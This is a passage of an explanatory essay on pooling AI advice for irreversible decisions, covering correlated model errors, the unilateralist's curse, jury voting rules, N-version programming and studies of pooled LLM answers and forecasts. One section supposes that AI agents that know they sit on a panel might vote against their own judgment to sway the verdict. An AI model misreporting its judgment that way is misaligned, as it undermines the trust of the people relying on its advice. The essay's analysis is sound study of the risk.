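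- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

Each model judged every item four times, which produced 174,384 votes.

Asking the same model again barely helped. The median latent correlation between a model's repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. Between downloadable models from different families, the average correlation was almost the same on good items (0.58) as on bad ones (0.60). Once Li and Hai adjusted for ability and task, models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than models from different families, so choosing models by brand is a poor substitute for measuring their errors.

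They then compared three ways of choosing a threshold, for five values of κ from 0.25 to 4. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items and measured the losses on the other half. Multiplied by 100, the average loss was 60.25 for a simple majority, 52.50 for a threshold chosen to suit κ on the assumption of independent errors, and 50.77 for a threshold that also took correlation into account. On this scale, someone who ignored the models and either approved everything or refused everything, whichever gave the lower loss, would have an average loss of 75.

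About 82% of the improvement over the majority rule came from matching the threshold to the costs. Modeling the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but added only 1.73 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), so the two thresholds must often have been almost equally good.

Correlation may still matter a lot for irreversible choices. The test only went up to κ = 4, and in the five-advisor example the damage grows with κ, because a strict threshold relies on the advisors not all making the same mistake.

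Larger panels didn't help much either. Increasing the panel from 3 members to 25 reduced the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 on three of the tasks but increased it by 0.025 on the mathematics problems, where many of the small models scored close to chance.

In the main test, the models had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let them reason, the estimated correlations on bad items fell for the downloadable models on all four tasks, though the fall in mathematics could have been chance. For the eight online models, the correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 on the misconceptions and from 0.90 to 0.84 on the factual claims, and neither change was statistically significant. Few pairs of these models made enough relevant errors to allow an estimate, so the figures are rough, but they are not evidence that a panel of stronger models would make more independent errors.

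### When a split vote is better evidence than a unanimous one

More approvals usually make an action look safer. This can fail if some bad actions fool everybody.

Suppose 10% of harmless kidney tumors look exactly like cancer, so that all five models recommend surgery. The models judge the other harmless tumors independently, and each recommends surgery for one in six of them. Each model then still approves surgery for 25% of harmless tumors overall. If they also independently approve surgery for 80% of cancers, the votes come out like this:

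| Votes for surgery | Share of cancers | Share of harmless tumors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 20.5% | 2.9% | 7 |
| 4 of 5 | 41.0% | 0.3% | 142 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 10.0% | 3 |

A 4–1 vote is very strong evidence of cancer, because the one dissent shows that the tumor isn't one that every model mistakes for cancer. A 5–0 vote leaves that possibility open, so it is weaker evidence than even a 3–2 vote.

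Li and Hai show that the one-factor model can produce the same reversal when errors are more correlated on bad actions than on good ones. In their nine-member example, eight approvals are better evidence than nine. If the two correlations are equal, more approvals are always better evidence. In their test, some pairs of models did have a higher correlation on bad items, especially for factual claims and misconceptions, but the average correlations on bad and good items hardly differed. This is a reason to test for a reversal rather than assume one. If a panel has a reversal, raising the number of approvals required won't fix it.

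### When one approval is enough

Someone who asks five models in turn and acts as soon as one says yes has set the threshold at one, perhaps without realizing it. With the independent advisors in the first table, they would approve 76% of bad actions, compared with 25% if they asked only one model. Correlation between the models lowers that rate, because five similar models give fewer chances of a mistaken yes.

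Groups face the same problem when any member can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, working paper 2013, journal article 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

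In one model, every agent wants the best outcome for everyone, and each estimates the value of an action with some unbiased random error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. If the five took a majority vote instead, the chance of going ahead would be only 3%. When any agent can act alone, the action goes ahead if the most optimistic estimate is positive, and that estimate tends to be too high.

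Bostrom and colleagues write that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible actions but also applies to reversible ones, since undoing a mistake takes resources. They also describe the opposite problem, in which any one member can block an action. In Norse mythology, the god Baldr could have returned from the underworld if everything in existence had wept for him, but one giantess refused. A unanimity rule gives every member the same power to block, so it has a high rate of false rejections.

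"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" covers situations in which any member of a group can take a step alone. Such steps are taken too often, because it takes only one member who overestimates their value. Under the paper's principle of conformity, members become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel this bias. They could share their information before deciding, hold a majority vote, or defer to existing laws and institutions. Each could also demand a higher estimated value before acting, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the estimate needed to justify acting rises from 0 for a lone agent to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

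Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against this principle. It would apparently have required Galileo to stop promoting the heliocentric theory, an implication they call "embarrassing for our argumentation". They suggest that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed, that humanity may have been lucky, or that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that they partly corrected for the curse. If that pressure to conform still exists, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

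Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with many such cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, which lack those later checks. By that standard, caution about acting alone is most useful just before the last chance to stop an irreversible action.

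Another reply, the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, considers how rational researchers would each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A researcher's choice matters only if nobody else would publish, and in that case the others probably all had doubts, which is a reason to hold back. But if everyone always holds back, their silence is no evidence of doubt, so a researcher with a favorable impression again has a reason to publish. In the post's equilibrium, researchers who favor publication publish only some of the time. With 15 researchers whose impressions are each 75% accurate, and with equal stakes on both sides, each one who favors publication would publish with a probability of about 15%.

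This reduces the curse but doesn't remove it. In the same model, a harmful paper would appear about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression. A majority vote would cut this to about 2%, so *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also recommends collaboration.

Real people seem to be less careful than the rational agents in this model. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges, and three supplemental studies with 847 more. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's simulation of one of the experiments, describes a game in which a group opens box A by default but must open box B if even one member chooses it. Each member gets a private hint about which box holds the prize, and the hints vary in reliability.

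Participants often acted when their own information only slightly favored acting, even though others might have known more, so they usually acted too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking actions that looked worthwhile. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this reluctance reduced the number of unwarranted actions. Lewis and colleagues did not design these experiments to test advice from AI, but a person who can say that a model recommended the action may feel less responsible and so lose some of that restraint.

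### Advisors who vote with the rule in mind

So far, every advisor has voted according to its own judgment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that jurors who must be unanimous may have a reason to vote against their own judgment. A juror's vote can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case, the others presumably saw evidence of guilt, so a juror with doubts may reasonably vote to convict too. If every juror reasons this way, the votes to convict lose much of their value as evidence.

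The same thing can happen on the panel of five independent advisors. Suppose one doubts an action and the other four approve. The approvals multiply the odds that the action is good by (0.8/0.25)⁴, or about 105, and the doubts multiply them by 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27. Together, the five opinions multiply the odds by about 28. If κ is below 28, an advisor who wants the best result should therefore approve despite having doubts. Requiring four approvals is better than requiring five exactly when κ is below 28, so advisors have a reason to vote against their own judgment only when unanimity is too strict a rule.

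When κ is 1, advisors with doubts approve anyway about 54% of the time in equilibrium. The panel then approves 11.8% of bad actions and refuses 38.6% of good ones, both worse than the 10.4% and 5.8% for an honest majority. When κ is 10, advisors with doubts approve only 11% of the time, and the false-acceptance rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can increase with the size of the jury.

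Experiments only partly support the theory that requiring a unanimous verdict leads jurors to vote against their own information and convict more innocent defendants. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that many people on juries of three or six voted to convict against their own information under unanimity, but the juries still convicted fewer innocent defendants than under majority rule. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) changed the theory by allowing either mistrials or limited communication among jurors. Under fairly general conditions, honest voting is then an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

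Whether the objection applies to AI advisors depends mostly on how people consult them. An advisor can vote strategically only if it knows or guesses the voting rule, cares about the panel's verdict and works out when its own vote would change that verdict. A model that answers in a separate conversation, with nothing to indicate that four others are answering the same question, can't do this. The models in Li and Hai's test voted alone, so strategic voting is unlikely to explain their shared errors.

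The risk is greater for AI agents that know they are on a panel, and researchers have begun to test agreement rules on such agents in simulated crises. *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2023) found that the performance of human juries under unanimity depended on how strategically their members thought, which depended on the complexity of the task. More capable models could make the problem worse, because they might follow the reasoning about decisive votes more easily than most jurors do. The simplest precaution is to ask each advisor for its own judgment of the action without revealing the threshold or the other votes. This is harder on a mixed panel, where the human members usually know the rule.

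## How often independently built systems fail together

Software engineers dealt with shared errors decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

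*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defense system. Each program had to check 15 conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

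Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's 2026 reanalysis, *Reliability via N-version programming?*. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. Over a million inputs, chance would give them about two joint failures, but they had 325.

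About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, and did not think the specification was at fault. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

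How often two programs fail together depends on more than whether they share a mistake, though. The cosine mistake made two programs fail together on only eight inputs, while some apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the code kept causing failures on the same inputs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes one way this can happen. If a program outputs yes when any one of several conditions is true, a mistake about one condition changes the output only when all the others are false. Two programs with mistakes about different conditions will tend to fail on the same inputs, because those are the only inputs on which either mistake matters. The launch specification contains many such combinations of conditions, so Bishop suspects that it is something of a worst case.

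The same could happen with medical advice. If three features of a tumor clearly show that it is cancerous, an advisor can misjudge a fourth and still get the diagnosis right. When a tumor is borderline, almost any misjudgment can change the diagnosis, so advisors with quite different weaknesses may still fail on the same cases.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students doing a class project, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. The critics also said their own experiments had produced different results.

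Nearly five years after first presenting their experiment, Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. Their own programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the critics' experiments, though that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They added that the critics' longer specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. In response to criticism that they had used students, they noted that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures were correlated with those of a program by a student with none. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, that had since rejected independence too.

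Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger case in this exchange, but they claimed less than people often say. They concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on this particular problem, and said explicitly that N-version programming might still be useful.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculate that a majority vote of three programs failed 19 times less often than a single program, averaged over all possible trios. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often. Assuming independence would therefore have greatly overstated the trio's reliability, though voting still had a large benefit.

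Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions are better than one version that gets all the money and effort, and that the advantage grows as the versions become more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues show that whether the advantage grows depends on the data. Removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs first reduced the benefit of voting but eventually increased it. In the NASA data, the benefit mostly shrank as the programs became more reliable. In the conditions where single programs failed most often, on 2.9% of inputs, a majority vote of three failed a twelfth as often as a single program. In the conditions where they failed least, on 0.004% of inputs, it failed about half as often. Neither experiment was designed to compare three ordinary versions with one better-funded version, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to know in advance whether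 the benefit of voting will grow or shrink with reliability.

The benefit might shrink partly because testing tends to remove mistakes unique to one team first. Bishop reports an experiment with reactor shutdown software in which only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification that all the teams shared. After acceptance testing, only 18 faults remained, but 10 of them came from the specification.

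Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that software versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. For critical systems on airliners, that means at most one failure in a billion hours, and a single copy would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

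### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment by giving the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. They used 23 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and asked each for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 made no mistakes on a million inputs.

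The other 21 programs failed together much more often than they would by chance. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with an expected 115. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these pairs came from different agent systems, so using a different tool or company did not guarantee different mistakes.

One geometric mistake caused most of the failures. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form an obtuse triangle, they also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the triangle's longest side. The programs therefore sometimes determined that the points would not fit when they would.

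Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from a part that is hard rather than ambiguous, since the question has a definite answer. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which matters only when the angle is extremely close to the limit.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible panels of three. However, more than half of that 387 came from one program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been 173. Voting was very good at removing the mistakes that only that program made, but did much less about the shared mistake. Nearly a third of the panels still failed on at least one input, and those panels averaged about 416 failures each.

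The experiment used one small problem and one program from each combination of agent, model and language. The models may have seen the specification in training, because Knight and Leveson printed it in their paper.

### When two language models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in models' answers. It covers more than 350 models, which answered multiple-choice questions for two public leaderboards or screened resumes. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time.

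The 60% figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It shows that in those cases they usually hadn't just guessed. It isn't the share of one model's mistakes that another model repeats, and it can't measure how often a second opinion would help, because it leaves out every question that only one of the two got wrong. For a yes-or-no choice, the figure would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

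Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, which is more worrying for anyone assembling a panel. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend, using a measure of overlapping mistakes that corrects for chance agreement.

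Better models can have more strongly correlated errors and still be wrong together less often. Suppose two older models are each wrong in 20% of cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. They are both wrong in 10.4% of cases. If two newer models are each wrong in 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.6, they are both wrong in only 3.1%. The newer pair is safer, but the second opinion adds less, because the second model is right in only 38% of the cases that the first gets wrong, compared with 48% for the older pair.

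Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they were worth only two independent judges. By the formula for averages, this happens when the errors of nine advisors have a correlation of about 0.44.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The 5.2% of mathematics problems that all 67 of Chen's models got wrong is only 17 problems out of 330, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The one-factor prediction of 2.1% used a single average correlation. When Chen fitted a separate correlation for every pair of models, the prediction rose only to 2.3%. Something makes all the models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict.

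This gap grows with the size of the pool, so it should be much smaller for a panel of three or five. The smaller gap doesn't make a small panel safer, because any five of the 67 models would all be wrong on the same 17 problems, and probably on others.

Some of the 17 may not be real failures. A program graded the answers by matching them to a key, and an earlier version of it had marked models down for giving long answers. The best model scored only 83.6%. Chen also left out models designed to reason at length before answering, which might have solved some of these problems.

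The format of the question affects how often all the models fail together. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science and found no question that all of them got wrong. Chen then removed the answer options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%).

Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. If 52 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about one in three million. The question will therefore almost never count as a joint failure, even though nobody could tell which model was right. With 18 models, the chance is still only 0.6%. The options also help a model rule out a wrong answer that isn't on the list. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with the options to 51% without them.

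The 12.7% figure is uncertain. Five language models graded the written answers by majority vote. The co-failure rate would have been 24.1% if an answer had needed all five graders' approval to count as correct, and 3.8% if it had needed only one's. The graders could also share errors with the models they graded. The questions that Chen dropped because of missing answers seem to have been harder, so the true rate could well be higher.

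The wording of a question can affect whether a panel's answers reveal a mistake. When a surgeon asks five advisors "Should this patient have surgery?", there are only two possible answers, so at least one advisor will often be right by accident. But if the surgeon asks the open question "What should be done for this patient?", all five could fail to mention a biopsy, and the surgeon would see no disagreement. Omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' medical tests, so a test that offers fixed options could badly understate this risk.

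### Forecasts that miss together

Decisions that can't be undone often depend on forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 already resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The three pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77.

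With a correlation of 0.77, the effective number of advisors is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. (Spiro's figure of 1.3 is the limit as the number of such models grows.) Averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

Measuring errors against a yes-or-no outcome creates a correlation by itself, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models share 77% of their biases. If two forecasters pick unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions where half the answers are yes, their errors will still be correlated. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and enters both errors in the same way, while each forecast adds a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the errors is therefore 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than any Spiro measured.

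Skill doesn't remove the problem either, because two forecasters who gave exactly the right probability for every uncertain event would have no bias but an error correlation of 1. If both say 70% and the event doesn't happen, both are off by the same amount. Spiro notes that human forecasters typically have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but this range is a fair comparison only if the human errors were also measured against yes-or-no outcomes.

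The effective number of 1.18 correctly measures how little averaging reduces the error, but it can't separate the remaining error caused by shared bias from that caused by unpredictable events. The difference matters for an irreversible choice because waiting can resolve uncertainty about the world but won't necessarily correct a bias.

The models shared some bias, as all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community, whose mean squared error was about half that of the best model. But these are old models, and they were given only the question and some background. They may have already known the answers to 27% of the questions from training, though excluding those questions hardly changed the correlation, which was 0.78. Newer models that can search for evidence might be more accurate individually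 without being any more independent, but these data don't show whether that is so.

Spiro also checked whether human forecasters had started to copy the models' errors, which would make people less useful on a mixed panel. On 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the community's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but the effect was not significant after adjusting for the tendency of both to move toward the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its own estimate, so this is weak evidence that forecasters weren't copying the models' errors.

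### Why the errors are shared

Independently built models may fail together because they learn from much the same text, because developers fine-tune them in similar ways, because they pick up misconceptions from human writing, or because some test questions are very hard or have a wrong answer in the key. These causes call for different remedies, and most of the evidence fits more than one cause.

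Wrong answer keys could produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues found. Good models would agree on the true answer, and the key would mark them all wrong. As models improved, these cases would make up a larger share of their "errors". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* contains results for 71 models on 13,868 questions from one of the two leaderboards. All 71 were marked wrong on one question, about a state election law. If they had guessed at random among four options, that would happen about once in a billion questions. Something must have drawn them away from the official answer, but a record of right and wrong answers can't show whether it was a common misconception or a faulty key, so someone who knows the law would have to check.

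Faulty answer keys can't be the whole explanation, though. Chen also tested 18 models on difficult programming problems, keeping only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models still failed on 5 of the 63 problems.

Difficulty alone would make models fail on the same questions, but not with the same wrong answer, because guesses would vary. The 60% agreement and the circle mistake both suggest that something besides difficulty leads models to the same error. In multiple-choice tests, part of the cause may be that question writers try to make wrong options tempting.

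Errors can be correlated even without shared training data. Knight and Leveson's students had varied backgrounds and studied at two universities, and they still made the same mistakes. This suggests that some problems lead to particular mistakes whether a person or a model attempts them.

Spiro offers more direct evidence that models pick up human biases. Across five subject categories, the models' average bias had a correlation of 0.87 with the bias of human forecasters before ChatGPT's launch. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points. But with only five categories, the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance, and it was −0.28 for questions resolved after the launch. The shared outcomes are also a problem here. If unusually few of the technology events happened, both models and people would look too optimistic about technology,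 even if the models hadn't learned that bias from people.

Comparing developers is the most common test, but it can't separate the effects of training data and fine-tuning, because models from one developer usually share both. It can show how much of the correlation is specific to a developer, which seems to be rather little. In Chen's tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 between families on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Li and Hai found no clear family effect after adjusting for ability and task. Most of the correlation must therefore come from something nearly all the models share, which could be the public internet, similar fine-tuning or the questions themselves. To separate these, researchers could test the same model before and after fine-tuning, or train two models on text that doesn't overlap, which Spiro leaves to future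 work.

Advisors on a panel usually also share the question they receive. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software to protect a nuclear reactor. When they tested the programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. A prompt serves as the requirements for a panel of models. If a surgeon describes a tumor incorrectly, or forgets to mention that the patient has a serious heart condition, all five models will work from the same faulty description, however different their training was. This may be the easiest cause of shared failure to address, since a colleague could write a second description from the original scans and records.

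## Tests of pooled AI answers against a single model

A surgeon can pool AI advice by asking one model the same question several times or by asking several different models. One model's answers vary because it generates text partly at random, and pooling them can remove only that randomness. Different models may also differ in their knowledge and blind spots, so pooling their answers could correct more mistakes.

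### Asking one model many times

The best-known method is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model works through a problem several times, and the final answer is the one it reaches most often. This worked well in mathematics, where wrong answers can differ from one another. If a model reaches the right number in 40% of attempts and no particular wrong number in more than 10%, the right number will usually be the most common answer in 25 attempts.

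A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it. If a model gives the right recommendation for a certain tumor in 40% of its attempts, the majority of 25 attempts is right only 15% of the time. For a tumor where the model is right in 60% of attempts, the majority is right 85% of the time. If the two kinds of tumor are equally common, voting makes the model's advice more consistent, but the advice is still right half the time.

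In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the bias and variance in a model's error separately. They had OpenAI's o4-mini answer a set of graduate-level science questions 320 times each, then averaged the probabilities it gave to the options over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers left about 3% of the variance. The bias did not change, as the formula for Galton's crowd predicts.

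Hägele and colleagues add that this kind of averaging is impractical for AI systems that act in the world, because their actions are often irreversible. It is still possible when the AI only gives advice, since a surgeon, for example, can collect all 32 answers before operating.

How much repetition helps depends on how much of a model's error is random. For rough numerical estimates, the random part seems to be small. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the attendees of a conference drank. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question and a random remainder.

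For the median model, the first part accounted for 91% of the variance. By the formula for correlated errors, 30 answers from such a model are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1 independent answers. Pooling 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by at most 5.4% in all but one case. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The exception was one model on a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, where more of the error was random and pooling reduced the total error by 22%. None of the models could reason at length before answering, so larger reasoning models might behave differently.

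Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found much the same on yes-or-no questions. They asked five downloadable models about facts, common sense, future events and difficult expert topics, and collected 25 answers per question at each of two levels of randomness. They then tried five ways of pooling the answers:

- taking the majority
- taking the most confident answer
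- weighting votes by confidence
- weighting votes by how popular the model expected its answer to be
- taking the answer that was more popular than the models predicted

No pooling rule consistently beat a single answer. On the factual questions, for example, majority voting raised one model's score from 74.0% to 79.9% but left another's at 69.9%. On the expert questions, it lowered a third model's score from 11.7% to 8.7%. All the methods did about as well as chance on questions about future events.

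The last rule, "surprisingly popular", chooses the answer that gets more support than people expected. It is meant to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people expect 92% to say so. "No" has more support than expected, so the rule correctly chooses it (the capital is Harrisburg). This works only if some members know the truth and realize that the others don't. The models were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was correct. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of what the rule recommended would have been right 80% of the time.

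That 80% comes from only 35 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, so very low scores are partly a result of that selection. The other sets had 100 questions each, too few to rule out a gain of several percentage points. Yes-or-no questions are probably one of the less favorable cases for majority voting, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider them the most favorable case for pooling. Most irreversible choices are ultimately between yes and no, so the result is still relevant to them.

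### Asking different models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled all five models, which gave 125 votes per question, and again no rule helped consistently. They also tested whether the models agreed only because they knew the same things, by showing them strings of 32 random characters and making them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, by up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that models can agree without shared knowledge, but it is weak evidence that they share misconceptions, because the cause could be trivial, such as a shared habit of picking a letter that appears in the string.

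Mixing models worked somewhat better on the Fermi questions. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the error depended almost entirely on how accurate the models were, and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were.

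In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 stronger models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the group as a whole knows the answer, but that reads too much into the number, because if 15 people guess at random among four options, at least one is right 98.7% of the time. As with Chen's multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses make joint failures rarer than they would be if the models had to write their own answers.

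Only five questions were missed by all 15 models, and some of these were weak tests of the models' knowledge of law. One concerned a resolution whose text the models did not have, and two had "both" or "none" as the correct option.

### Forecasting with several models

Some of the most encouraging results come from forecasting. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions and found it statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and a pooled forecast can match a human crowd without beating the best single model.

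*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 newer and older models with several ways of pooling their answers. The main test used 94 prediction-market questions that were resolved after every model's training data ended. Two pooling rules trained on 160 earlier questions beat all the individual models. Their mean squared errors were 0.241 and 0.264, compared with 0.313 for a plain average of the models.

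Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The plain average and one of the two learned rules did worse than that, and the other learned rule did only slightly better. Much of the learned rules' gain over the plain average may have come from less confident forecasts. However, they were also better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Given one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, they gave the true one the higher probability 63% to 66% of the time, compared with half the time for the plain average. The models could not search for news, which probably explains part of their poor performance.

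Mixing models also seems to help when they get relevant information before forecasting. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models, using 113 questions. The best mix had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

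Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it lowered the pooled score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. The search allowed at most three forecasts from any model, which ruled out using five from the best one, but a separate analysis without this limit also favored a mix. Aitchison and colleagues chose the mix using the same questions they scored it on, which probably exaggerates the gain.

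In a larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker AI forecasters can replace a stronger one. They compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 groups, a weighted pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model's score, and in all 16 a pair came within 5% of it. But each group had about 70 pairs, and a group seems to count as a success if any of them did well enough. Someone making a real decision would have to know which pair to use. Adding more models did not reliably help.

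In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, pooling the models' forecasts mostly made them worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the best model's predictions and the outcomes. Combining all 20 models, or just the top three, gave a lower correlation. One pair of strong models reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

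### Choosing and weighting the members

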